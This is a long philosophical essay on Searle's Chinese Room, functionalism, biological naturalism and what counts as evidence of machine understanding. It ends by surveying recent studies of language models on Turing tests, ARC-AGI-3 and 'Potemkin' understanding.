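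This works only if experience depends on the pattern as a whole. Otherwise surgeons could replace the visual parts of Joe's brain first, and he would have normal hearing, no visual experience, and a firm belief that he could see. Mogensen therefore assumes that activity in one part of the brain produces experience only as part of a wider pattern of brain activity. On this assumption, a working replacement for brain tissue might do more harm than a stroke, and it is hard to see why it should. A stroke that destroys someone's visual cortex leaves a smaller pattern, made entirely of neurons, and she can still hear. A perfect silicon replacement for the same tissue would leave a mixed pattern, which might put her hearing in doubt.

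Mogensen also defends the sudden disappearance in step 4. If someone writes that Teru is wearing bright yellow socks, again and again in ever fainter pencil, the socks described are just as bright each time, until the writing is too faint to be a sentence at all. Perhaps experiences likewise represent the world just as vividly until whatever carries them fails. The analogy shows how a gradual change could have an abrupt effect, although it may suit Pylyshyn's question about meaning better than Chalmers's question about how things feel.

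In his companion argument, Chalmers supposes that silicon produces a different experience from neurons, such as blue where there was red. Somewhere in the series there must be two cases that differ in no more than a tenth of the brain but differ noticeably in experience. Surgeons could install the silicon version of that tenth in someone's head as a backup. Flipping a switch between the two versions would change her experience of an apple from red to blue and back, but she would notice nothing, because her organisation would stay the same. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, finds nothing absurd in this, because introspection might well miss a real change if the front of the brain receives exactly the same signals either way. According to Mogensen, Chalmers now regards the fading argument as stronger.

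The fading argument does not prove that silicon could support experience, but it makes a flat denial harder to defend. A biological naturalist has to accept the possibility of Joe, the sudden disappearance of experience, or something like Mogensen's holism, unless he denies that a chip could do everything a neuron does. Chalmers allows for this denial, because his principle covers only systems that share the brain's organisation. If no silicon system could share it, the principle would still be true, but it would not help anyone build a conscious computer.

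### From chips to the man in the room

Chalmers extends the series to Searle's example by replacing the neurons with tiny people instead of chips, each doing one neuron's job. Each person then takes on the work of more neurons, keeping written records of each neuron's state, until one person does all the work. If the marks on paper still affect one another as the neurons did, the same reasoning suggests that the system has experiences, though the person does not share them.

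The doubling up is the weakest step in this argument, because a single clerk, like the man imagining the pipes, has to work through the neurons one at a time. A computationalist will say that this makes no difference. But someone who thinks that experience depends on neurons acting together in time can accept that the chips would support experience and deny that the clerk would, without giving biology any more importance than Chalmers does.

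Chalmers's argument also starts from a neuron-by-neuron copy of a whole brain. It therefore gives some reason to think that there is a second set of experiences in the man's head only if he has memorised a brain simulation. It does not apply to programs that get their answers in some other way, such as SAM.

### Searle's turn to consciousness

Searle said little about consciousness in his 1980 article. Thirty years later he summarised it as having shown that running a program is not enough for "consciousness or intentionality", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this. Around 1990 he had linked consciousness to intentionality through what he called the connection principle, which holds that an unconscious state can be about something only if it is the kind of state that could become conscious. On this view, someone asleep still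 believes that Paris is in France because she could wake up and think so. A machine that could never be conscious would then have no beliefs and understand nothing.

Terence Horgan went further in 2013, taking the real moral of the Chinese Room to be that original intentionality requires inner states whose felt character is inherently about something. (Intentionality is "original" if, unlike a road sign's, it does not depend on an interpreter.) On this view, the Chinese-answering system lacks understanding because there is nothing it is like to be that system.

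One reason to accept the link is that understanding seems to have a feel of its own. In 1994 the philosopher Galen Strawson compared a Frenchman with an Englishman who knows no French, both listening to the news in French. They hear the same sounds but have very different experiences, and Strawson thought the difference lay in the experience of understanding. Sceptics reply that the difference may be sensory, because the Frenchman hears separate words where the Englishman hears a continuous stream, and the words call up images and feelings.

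A psychological experiment makes that reply harder to defend. In 1972 John Bransford and Marcia Johnson played people a passage about arranging things into groups, not doing too many at once, and repeating the procedure later. Those who knew beforehand that it was about washing clothes found it much easier to follow and remembered about twice as much. Everyone heard the same familiar English words, so the difference was not in picking out words from noise. A sceptic can still say that the informed listeners pictured a pile of laundry. This is hard to rule out because people disagree about how much imagery they have, and introspection is the only obvious way to check.

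Even if understanding has a distinctive feel, that feel may not be essential to it. People often feel that they understand how a zip works until somebody asks them to explain it. A reader can also take in a page with no particular sense of understanding it, and later show that she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example. Someone asks you for the sum of 5 and 7, and you answer 12, but you consciously experienced hearing and understanding a question about 10 and 14. If this happened regularly and you always answered correctly, it would be tempting to say that you had understood the question and that your experience had misled you.

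These cases count against treating the *feeling* of understanding as understanding. They don't refute the connection principle, because everyone in them is conscious. Refuting it would require something that plainly understood language but had no experiences, and the two sides dispute whether such a thing could exist. Animals don't clearly help. We say that a dog understands "walk" without first settling what its inner life is like, but most people who say this probably assume that it has one.

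The encyclopedia raises the further difficulty for Searle that natural selection could not have favoured real understanding over the imitation if creatures that merely behaved as if they understood would do just as well at hunting, mating and avoiding predators. Searle can reasonably reply that evolution had to work with living tissue, where the processes that produce clever behaviour may also produce consciousness. It would not follow that other ways of producing the behaviour also produce consciousness.

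### A nation in pain

*Troubles with Functionalism*, by Block, predates the Chinese Room by two years and contains an example that is about experience from the start. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, every person in China receives a list of telephone numbers. Anyone whose phone rings calls the people on their list, who then do the same. Nobody needs to say anything, because only the pattern of calls matters, and it reproduces the pattern of firing in the brain of somebody in pain. If pain is a matter of causal organisation, something is now in pain, even if none of the callers are.

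Most people find this very hard to believe. Chalmers answers that it is just as surprising that a hundred billion neurons can produce experience, and they do. Still, this disbelief seems stronger for pain than for language. Suppose the lists copy the brain of an English speaker, and the system gives sensible answers in English. We could naturally say that the nation, or something that it makes up, understands English in some sense, even if none of the callers do. We already say that a company knows how to build an airliner when no single employee does, but we don't say that a company is in pain when none of its employees are.

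In 2008 Joshua Knobe and Jesse Prinz found in surveys that people thought it natural to say that a corporation intends or knows something, but odd to say that it feels upset. Later critics suggested that people who say a company knows something are talking about its members, in which case the surveys are not evidence about group minds. But the contrast still suggests that our ordinary idea of understanding is less tied to experience than our idea of pain. This affects how much Searle can conclude from the example of the nation. If the example shows that organisation is not enough for pain, a functionalist about understanding can agree, and add that understanding, unlike pain, need not involve any feeling.

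### Living machines and meat machines

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) gives the most developed recent defence of a biological view, arguing that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He takes the term "biological naturalism" from Searle but uses it for the slightly different view that only living systems are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. Searle had required the right causal powers and left open what could have them. Seth also allows for conscious artefacts, since he says that life need not be based on carbon, and he thinks they become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

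Seth separates consciousness from intelligence, which he defines as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He thinks we conflate the two because language and reasoning seem special to us, and because we readily see ourselves in things that talk. This distinction helps rebut the idea that machines will become conscious simply by becoming more intelligent. But he counts linguistic competence as part of intelligence, so unless understanding requires consciousness, his argument doesn't bear on whether machines understand language.

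Seth's case against computational functionalism begins with the limits of Turing computation, in which a machine manipulates a finite set of symbols by a finite set of rules. Digital computers can only approximate processes that vary continuously. The theory of computation also covers the order of steps but not their duration, whereas exact timing may matter in a brain. His other examples include electromagnetic fields and neurotransmitters that diffuse freely between cells. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious*, an introduction to an interview with Seth, adds that some neurons interact with the body's metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism too.

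Functionalists can answer the point about approximation by noting that brains are noisy. If differences smaller than the noise had large effects on how people thought, people would be less reliable than they are. A simulation accurate to within the noise should therefore behave much as a brain does. Seth could reply that similar behaviour isn't the issue, and that simulated metabolism keeps nothing alive, which returns the argument to the storm example. But as Seth notes, one can be a functionalist without being a computationalist. If timing and fields turned out to be essential, a machine with the right timing and fields might be conscious whatever it was made of.

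Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, the view has a misleading name, and it allows for more kinds of conscious machine than the name suggests. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes the related complaint that it is often unclear which property of animals computers are supposed to lack, or why that property should matter. On one version of biological naturalism, computers lack some broad functional capacity, such as having a metabolism or organising themselves in the right way. He finds neither this version nor the alternative entirely compelling.

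In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (*Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, 2026), Block suggests that consciousness may depend on both the causal roles in the brain's computations and the biological mechanisms that fill them. He thinks scientists who favour computational theories have neglected this possibility.

One could reply that the mechanisms may also be computations, on a smaller scale. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *Does consciousness require biology?* (2025), a blog post on the paper, Block accepts that this is arguable, but says that anyone who keeps looking at lower levels will eventually reach something that isn't computational. He is surely right, since even a laptop depends on the physics of silicon. But no functionalist denies that there are mechanisms beneath the computations. Block still needs evidence that these mechanisms affect experience, which is hard to get while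 every creature we are confident is conscious has much the same ones. In a reply to Seth, he has called his own argument against conscious AI "speculative".

Block was also an early critic of Searle's inference from the man to the system. He can consistently hold that the man in the room implements something that understands Chinese while doubting that anything there has experiences beyond the man's own, but only if something without experiences can understand.

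### What the memorising man could show about experience

If understanding requires conscious experience, the man's report carries more weight, because he is well placed to know that Chinese characters bring him no experience of understanding. But if Maudlin is right about separate minds, the report can't rule out a second stream of experience. To rule one out, Searle needs an independent reason to think that programs can't produce experience. Memorising the rules doesn't supply that reason, so it would have to come from Searle's biological view, and internalisation would then illustrate that view without supporting it.

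If understanding does not require experience, the blankness the man feels when he looks at the characters matters much less. His failure to understand Chinese then consists in what he can't do with the symbols, which functionalists can explain. Whether the Chinese-answering system understands would depend on its own organisation and connections with the world. Even if Seth and Block are both right about consciousness, a machine that felt nothing might still understand what a hamburger is.

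## What counts as evidence that a system understands

Suppose an engineer claims to have built a machine that feels nothing but understands what a hamburger is. We could judge the claim by our intuitions about the case, by what the machine says and does, or by how it works inside. Searle relied mostly on intuitions about such cases. Turing proposed to judge machines by their conversation, and functionalists value conversation mainly as evidence of inner organisation.

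### How the case strikes people

Ned Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that Searle's argument depends for its force on intuitions that certain things do not think, meaning judgements that seem right before anyone has argued for them. Daniel Dennett, commenting in the same issue, called the Chinese Room an "intuition pump", a story whose details steer its audience towards one judgement. Dennett was fond of such stories, but he later argued that this one steers people away from what matters. A program that could explain a joke would need memories, knowledge of the world, an ability to reason and perhaps something like emotions. Readers who picture a man matching squiggles in a ledger don't picture any of these, though Searle never denied that the program could have them all.

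Suppose the man in Searle's thought experiment had to do the calculations of a language model that uses 49 billion parameters, or stored numbers, to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, so one token requires about 98 billion operations. A typical step would be multiplying 0.013 by −2.4. At one operation a second, without sleep, he would need about 3,100 years to produce a single token and 62,000 years to produce a reply of twenty. This doesn't refute Searle, who can say that 98 billion meaningless steps are no better than one. But nobody has any experience of what so many steps might produce together, so first impressions of whether the process involves understanding seem to be weak evidence.

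In the Churchlands' luminous room, someone moves a magnet by hand in the dark. A sceptic sees no light and rejects Maxwell's theory that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands gave him an argument in the same form as Searle's axioms: electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces alone neither amount to luminance nor are enough for it. His first impression is wrong because the magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but a hand can move it only a few times a second, far too slowly to produce visible light, which oscillates more than 400 trillion times a second.

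The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but objected that his argument exploits our ignorance of how thought and meaning work. They compared it to a "luminous room", in which someone waves a magnet in the dark, sees no light and concludes that light can't be electromagnetic waves. The criticism is fair, but the comparison has a weakness. Physicists accepted Maxwell's theory because his equations gave a speed for the waves that was close to the measured speed of light, and because Heinrich Hertz later produced and detected waves of other frequencies. No comparable theory allows anyone to calculate that enough computation, done fast enough, would produce understanding. The luminous room gives us good reason to distrust the intuition that computation can't produce understanding, but it doesn't show that it can.

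Steven Pinker thinks the intuition goes wrong because Searle has slowed the computations down until we no longer think of them as understanding, just as the sceptic has slowed the waves down until we no longer see them as light. A computer running the 49-billion-parameter model at fifty tokens a second would work about five trillion times as fast as the man. Dennett made a bolder claim in 1987, that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence itself, because a creature that can't work out what is happening in time to react is not intelligent in practice, however complex it is.

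According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tim Maudlin disagrees with Dennett and holds that extreme slowness doesn't violate any necessary condition for thought or consciousness. The encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we fail to understand our own languages. Maudlin seems to be right about understanding, since the conversation would go on as before if the people outside the room slowed down as much as the man. Dennett's view also creates a problem for defenders of strong AI, because it implies that the right program isn't enough unless it runs fast enough. Pinker's view avoids this problem because he claims only that slowness misleads us.

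Pinker also says that Searle is merely exploring how people use the English word "understand". He cites a science fiction story in which aliens can't believe that human beings think, because human heads are full of meat. Block likewise suggested that we might have to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turned out to belong to the same natural kind as people. Biologists made a similar revision when they stopped counting whales as fish, though whales look and swim like fish. But they had a successful theory to justify the change, and redefining a word without one proves little. In 1978, Roger Schank explained that by "understand" he meant that SAM could create a linked causal chain of concepts representing a story, which it could. By 2015, he was saying that no computer could understand what you told it.

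Intuitions are most reliable where people have had practice and have found out when they were wrong. Everyone has met people who don't know a language and has seen what they can't do, so the judgement that the man in Searle's example knows no Chinese is reliable. Nobody has had such practice with systems made up of a man's arithmetic, so the judgement that there is no understanding anywhere in the system lacks that support.

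### What philosophers say about the room

In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, roughly 1,030 professional philosophers answered the question about the Chinese Room. Of these, 67.1% accepted or leaned towards "doesn't understand", 17.8% chose "understands", and 14.9% answered in some other way. If people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough are included, the shares for "doesn't understand" and "understands" are 60.0% and 16.0%. Only 23% of the philosophers invited completed the survey, but the numbers hardly changed when the organisers corrected for gender and specialism.

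This may be weaker support for Searle than it looks. PhilPeople's *Survey questions* gives the wording as just "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?", which leaves open the most important issue, who or what is supposed to do the understanding. Someone who gives the systems reply could truthfully choose "doesn't understand" if she took the question to be about the man.

Some functionalists probably answered that the room doesn't understand. In the same survey, 337 respondents (33.0%) favoured functionalism about consciousness, making it the most popular view. Only 184 answered that the room understands, so at least 153 functionalists did not give that answer. One respondent's published answers, on PhilPeople's *My Survey Responses*, lean towards both functionalism and "doesn't understand". Another functionalist on PhilPeople accepted neither option and wrote in "Systems view".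 Most of Searle's apparent supporters were not necessarily hostile to thinking machines either, since 39.2% of those asked accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. The survey is good evidence that few philosophers think the man understands Chinese, but hardly anyone disputes that.

### Conversation as a criterion and as evidence

Turing wanted to test machines without letting people's first impressions of them affect the result. According to Scientific American's *Electric Thoughts?*, he took his test from a parlour game in which an interrogator questions an unseen person in another room to work out whether they are a man or a woman. In Turing's version, a computer tries to pass for a human being. Because the interrogator can't see the contestants, she can't mark the computer down for being made of metal and wires.

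One can treat passing a test of understanding as a criterion, so that anything that passes thereby has a mind, or as evidence, which might mislead. In The New York Review of Books, Searle ascribed the first view to his opponents, calling it strong AI's "Criterion of the Mental", which holds that a system that can convince a competent expert that it has mental states really has them. In 2002 the AI researchers Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt conceded that Searle had refuted "logical" strong AI, the claim that whatever passes the test must understand. They defended an "empirical" version, that it is possible to program a computer to meet the ordinary criteria of understanding, and insisted that nobody could settle the matter without a definition that supplies a test.

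One reason to reject correct answers as the criterion for understanding is that very different programs can produce them. In Scientific American (1990), the Churchlands explain why many people expected some machine to pass the Turing test. Nobody knows which function takes a person's inputs to her outputs, but if a step-by-step procedure can compute it, so can a suitable machine. That machine would give the right answers, but this doesn't settle how it arrives at them, which functionalists think affects whether it understands.

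### How anyone knows about other minds

A common reply to Searle, which he heard at Yale, is that we know other people understand Chinese only by their behaviour, so if a computer behaves as well as they do, consistency requires us to credit it with understanding too. Searle answered that the problem is what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do. He thought that computation and its outputs could occur without understanding. Cognitive scientists take it for granted that minds are real and knowable, as physicists do with physical objects.

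That is a good answer to anyone who thinks understanding is nothing more than good behaviour, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know which things have minds. We can presuppose that our neighbours understand what they say, but we can't presuppose the same of aliens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that reserving judgement about aliens until after a brain scan might be risky, because it could offend them.

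Searle said that we ascribe beliefs and desires to dogs and apes because we can't otherwise make sense of their behaviour, and because they are made of similar stuff to us, with recognisable eyes, noses and skin. The second reason doesn't apply to his imagined Martians, whose brains have a different chemistry. If their behaviour alone is enough evidence that they think, behaviour should count for something in a machine too. If it isn't, Searle needs another way to find out whether Martians think, and he didn't describe one.

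### When knowing the mechanism defeats the evidence

AI researchers at Berkeley and Stanford offered Searle a "combination reply", in which a robot behaves exactly like a person and has a computer in its skull that simulates every synapse of a human brain. Searle agreed it would be rational, and indeed irresistible, to ascribe intentionality to this robot as long as we knew nothing more about it. But he thought we would do so only because of its appearance and behaviour. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for the behaviour, he thought, we would stop ascribing intentionality to the robot and regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy".

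Searle's claim is doubtful as a prediction about people. Pinker recalls an episode of *The Twilight Zone* in which a man falls in love with an android even though he knows from the start that she is one. The claim is better read as being about what it would be reasonable to believe, and in some cases discovering the mechanism does destroy the evidence of understanding. In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do sums by tapping a hoof, until a psychologist found that the horse was reacting to small movements his questioners made unknowingly. A famous eighteenth-century chess machine also turned out to have a man hidden inside.

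In both cases, the investigators found that somebody else had been doing the work. A program might be like that if it only replayed answers its programmers had written. But we can't conclude that a system lacks understanding just because we can explain its behaviour without mentioning understanding. A complete account of a Chinese speaker's neurons could explain every sound she made without mentioning understanding, yet she understands Chinese. Searle would say that neurons produce understanding and programs don't. But then his conclusion about the robot depends on his view of programs, so he can't use the robot to support that view. A functionalist would say that whether the robot understands depends on which program it is running.

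### Block's lookup table

In 1981 Block described a machine that gives all the right answers in what is clearly the wrong way. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had raised a similar possibility in 1956. The machine works like this:

1. Programmers list every possible conversation up to a certain length.
2. They keep only the conversations in which the machine's side is sensible.
3. When someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with that remark, and prints the next line.
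4. When the person replies, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far, and again prints the next line.

A lookup table covering every possible conversation in Chinese would be enormous. Suppose a conversation is a string of 1,000 characters, each drawn from a set of 3,000. There are 3,000¹⁰⁰⁰ such strings, or about 10³⁴⁷⁷. Most are nonsense, but even if only ten characters could sensibly come next at each point, 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would remain, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

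Block's machine has a recorded reply ready for every conversation. Nobody could build it, but Block needed it only as a counterexample to the definition of intelligence as a disposition to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. If a machine with that disposition but no intelligence is possible, the definition is false. Block thought his machine was such a case, because all the intelligence it displayed belonged to its programmers.

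A behaviourist has to say that the machine understands Chinese as long as its table has an entry for the conversation, but a functionalist can deny it. Changing the home of the Chinese speaker's mother from Harbin to Dalian in the memorised program would also change the answers about trains and the weather. In the table, each conversation about the mother has its own entry, so changing one entry would make the machine say "Dalian" in that conversation and still say "Harbin" in all the others. One could call all the entries that mention her a belief, but they do not jointly affect anything, so nothing in the machine plays the part that a belief plays in a person.

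Functionalists and Searle agree that Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, does not understand. Searle accused AI researchers of a residual behaviourism and called the Turing test "unashamedly behavioristic". In 2002 Georges Rey objected that Searle attributes the "blackbox" character of behaviourism to functionalism, though functionalists care how a system produces its behaviour. The same confusion may explain part of the appeal of Searle's example. His description of the Chinese subsystem would fit an entry in Block's table, and most people rightly doubt that a table understands. Searle meant his conclusion to cover every program, but it is much less obvious for a program that reasons about trains and the weather.

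### Measuring generalisation against storage

Two recent papers try to turn the difference between a table and a better program into a number. Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, defines the "intelligence density" of a system S as

> I(S) = log N(S) / C(S)

where N is the number of independent outputs that the system can produce and C is the length of its full description, including any stored data. Two outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to give a shorter description of the other. A system *memorises* if its description has to grow with the number of outputs. It *knows* a subject if the description stays the same length while the number of correct outputs grows without limit.

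A table of single-digit multiplication has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, so its density is log₂ 100 / 700, or roughly 0.01, and it falls as the table grows. If the usual procedure for multiplying takes 2,000 bits to write down, its density is about 0.03 for pairs of ten-digit numbers and 3.3 for pairs of thousand-digit numbers, and it keeps rising as the numbers get longer. Choi also calculates the density of a small version of Block's machine, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and conversations of 100 words. It has 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its density is about 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

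Choi argues that Searle's rulebook must contain real procedures, because an interrogator can ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers, and no finite book can list the infinitely many answers. This is correct, but only finitely many such questions can fit in a conversation of limited length, so the argument doesn't rule out Block's lookup table in principle. The table's size rules it out in practice. Also, a contestant who could multiply any two numbers of a thousand digits each would fail to pass for a human.

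The definition has an odd result for electronic adding circuits. Choi concludes that such a circuit computes sums without knowing addition, because it needs more parts for each extra digit and so its density stays about the same. The written procedure counts as knowing addition because Choi leaves working memory out of the description. But someone adding two very long numbers also needs more paper for each extra digit. Whether she differs from the circuit depends on whether the paper is part of the system, a question the original Chinese Room also raises.

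A greater difficulty is that even a trivial program can produce unlimited different outputs from a fixed description. One line of code is enough to answer every statement X with "Why do you say that X?", much as Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, which Searle mentions, often turned a person's statement back into a question. Choi can reply that these are not correct answers over the whole of Chinese conversation, but the argument then depends mostly on the notion of a correct answer, and the correct answers to questions about hamburgers depend on what hamburgers are like. Choi claims to refute Searle's axiom that syntax is not sufficient for semantics wherever correctness can be specified, but does so by treating meaning as whatever arrangement of operations yields correct outputs. Searle had already accepted that a computer prints 4 when asked for 2 plus 2, but denied that it knew what the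 4 meant.

Fagan (2026), in *Revisiting Classic Thought Experiments to Measure Consciousness for Artificial Intelligence Safety*, divides the amount of successful output over a period by the amount of information a system must keep in order to produce it:

> κ = W / I

Suppose two systems each produce 1,000 correct Chinese characters, with 3,000 to choose from each time. W is then 1,000 × ln 3,000, or about 8,000 units, for both. If the first system is a table covering a trillion situations with an average reply of 20 characters, its κ is 1,000 divided by 20 trillion, or 5 × 10⁻¹¹. If the second is a program that takes a million units to describe, its κ is about 0.008, which is 160 million times as high, although the two systems performed equally well.

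Fagan calls κ "operational consciousness", which is misleading because nothing in the definition concerns experience. The score is also strange because it doubles if the table goes on answering for twice as long, though nothing inside the table has changed. And if a compact program talked as well as a person whose brain took more information to describe, the program would count as more conscious than the person.

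Both measures separate stored answers from answers a system works out, and a functionalist should welcome that. But a short description is at best a sign of the right organisation. To find out whether a system has something like a belief about Harbin, one has to alter the relevant part and see what else changes.

### Which findings should change whose mind

Probability theory gives a way to state how strongly a finding supports a hypothesis. Let U be the hypothesis that a system understands, and E some piece of evidence. Then

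> P(U given E) / P(not-U given E) = P(U) / P(not-U) × P(E given U) / P(E given not-U)

The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability of the evidence if the system understands divided by its probability if the system doesn't. A ratio above 1 favours understanding, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should not change anyone's opinion.

Suppose a functionalist thinks there is a 20% chance that a system has the right organisation, or odds of 1 to 4. The system then chats pleasantly for five minutes. She would expect this from 90% of systems with the right organisation and 30% of those relying on stock phrases. The chat is therefore three times as likely if the system has the right organisation, so her odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the system had instead handled hours of unfamiliar problems, which she would expect from 80% of systems with the right organisation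 and 1% of the others, the ratio would be 80 and her 20% would become about 95%.

Block's machine, which looks up its replies in a table, would pass even the longer Turing test without understanding anything, so passing the test can't be what defines understanding. The example barely weakens a pass as evidence of understanding, though, because no such machine could exist. Simpler ways of cheating are a more serious concern, such as a system that has stored the answers to the exact questions on the test.

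The ratio depends on what a person takes understanding to be. For a machine that everyone knows to run a program on ordinary chips, the ratios might look roughly like this:

| Finding | Functionalist | Defender of grounding | Biological naturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| It converses well about unfamiliar problems | Well above 1 | Slightly above 1 | 1 |
| It replays stored answers | Well below 1 | Below 1 | 1 |
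| Altering one stored fact changes the related answers and no others | Well above 1 | Slightly above 1 | 1 |
| It picks out a hamburger from a description | Above 1 if perception is part of the role | Well above 1 | 1 |
| A man running its program by hand says he understands nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The man's report has a ratio of 1 for everybody, since he would say the same whether or not the system understood.

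Conversation is weak evidence of understanding for someone who thinks that words need grounding in perception, because a system that has only ever processed text might talk about hamburgers just as well as one that has seen them. She could get better evidence by asking the system to find things. For example, she could describe an unfamiliar dish, put ten dishes in front of the system's camera, and see which one it chooses. A system that guessed would have a 1 in 100,000 chance of choosing correctly five times in a row. Passing is weaker evidence of understanding than that figure suggests, because a device that merely sorts pictures might also pass, but she would still learn far more from this test than from another hour of conversation.

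For the biological naturalist, every entry is 1. If Searle knows the program, he can predict the machine's answers without knowing whether its chips have the brain's causal powers, so he learns nothing about those powers from the answers. A functionalist who knew the whole program, and exactly how the machine ran it, would also learn nothing more from the answers. Unlike Searle, though, she treats the program itself as evidence. In practice, few people know a complicated program that well, and a functionalist who doesn't can still learn something about its organisation from its answers.

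A biological naturalist could count it as evidence of understanding if a machine's parts worked as living neurons do, for much the same reason that Searle gave for ascribing minds to dogs. Evidence that the biology matters apart from the organisation is harder to find. Surgeons could try the neuron-replacement experiment on a volunteer, but the chips would be designed to send the same signals as the neurons, so the volunteer would report that everything was fine whether or not he still understood. Or suppose a drug blocked a chemical process that a naturalist believes to be essential. If every neuron still fired as before, the patient would say exactly what he would have said without the drug. If the firing changed and he stopped making sense, a functionalist could attribute that to the change in organisation.

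## What studies of current language models show

Searle meant his argument to apply to any program, including ones nobody could have written in 1980. Some language models now converse far better than SAM did, and researchers can also examine their internal workings.

### Passing for human

In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators exchange typed messages with a person and a machine at the same time and then decide which was the person. The participants, 126 students and 158 paid online workers, took turns as interrogators and human contestants. They played 1,023 games of up to five minutes, with a median of eight messages.

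Jones and Bergen gave some models a "persona" prompt with instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Others received only basic information and the instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. For comparison, the study also included Weizenbaum's ELIZA.

| Machine | Prompt | Games in which the interrogator took it for the person |
|---|---|---|
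| GPT-4.5 | Persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B | Basic | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 | Basic | 36% |
| ELIZA | None | 23% |
| GPT-4o | Basic | 21% |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would win about half its games. GPT-4.5 won many more than half with the persona prompt, so the interrogators weren't just guessing. The result for LLaMa is less certain, because the students chose it as the human in 49 of 108 games, which is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 55%. In a later round of 396 fifteen-minute games, GPT-5 won 59%, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%.

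The Turing test seems to measure how well a machine matches people's idea of a person. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some of their most accurate verdicts came when they judged that the contestant who didn't know something was the human. GPT-4o did no better than ELIZA, even though it knows more. Jones and Bergen themselves suggest that the test measures humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence.

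Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that a model would fail to pass as a person in Finnish, because it had less Finnish text to learn from and because everyday Finnish differs markedly from the formal language. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own instructions for playing a person. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 of the 36 judges correctly identified the person, 16 chose the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on linguistic cues were wrong more often than right, largely because they took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author. With only 36 games, a result this poor would turn up about one time in five even if Finnish judges could in general pick the person 60% of the time.

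Results differ when the judges are language models or the dialogues are spoken. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), language models had to identify which of two dialogues involved only people, and Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly about 78% of the time. So machine conversation can contain detectable signs of its origin even if people miss them. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), human judges of spoken dialogues were correct about 73% of the time.

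Segersven and Henttonen argue that Searle and Block, who objected that a machine could pass by surface mimicry, underestimated how much competence fluent conversation requires. They may be right about the competence, but Searle's thought experiment already assumes that the man passes for a native speaker. The results therefore don't settle whether the man's failure to understand Chinese shows that the system doesn't understand it either.

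### Games without instructions

A system could do well at small talk by recombining familiar phrases. That approach is less likely to work on ARC-AGI-3, a test run by the ARC Prize Foundation. Its small games come without instructions, so a player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. According to the foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people can solve all of the games, whereas the best AI model at release scored about 0.5%.

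By September, the best score was much higher. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with its standard "harness", which is the fair figure to compare with other companies' models. The model scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines a harness as the code wrapped around a model that controls how the model is called. The harness assembles the model's prompts, processes its answers, keeps track of the state of the task and operates any other tools. The paper treats an agent as a model plus a harness.

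This raises the same question as the systems reply did about the man and his ledger. If the same model scores 63% with one harness and nearly 100% with another, the higher score belongs to the model and the harness together. A model's failure to solve a game with a worse harness doesn't show that the model and a better harness together can't solve it. Searle would reply by having the man memorise the harness as well as the ledger.

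A functionalist should treat the scores as good evidence that the models don't rely on stored answers, since no one could have stored the right moves for games that the models' developers hadn't seen. The evidence is limited because companies can train their models on similar games. Searle could accept any score, since someone could follow rules for exploring a game without knowing that it was a game.

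### Correct definitions and wrong examples

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) describe GPT-4o correctly explaining an ABAB rhyme scheme, completing a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognising that it didn't rhyme. They named such cases after Potemkin villages, façades supposedly built to hide the absence of real villages.

Their argument starts from why exams work on people. Someone who wrongly thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so a few well-chosen questions will expose it. Let f\* be the correct way of sorting examples of a concept from non-examples, and let F be the set of ways in which people actually sort them. A set of questions S is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set for which:

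> if f is in F, and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

Any person who answers those questions correctly understands the concept, but this guarantee covers only the ways people misunderstand things. If a model can misunderstand a concept in some other way, it can pass the exam without understanding the concept.

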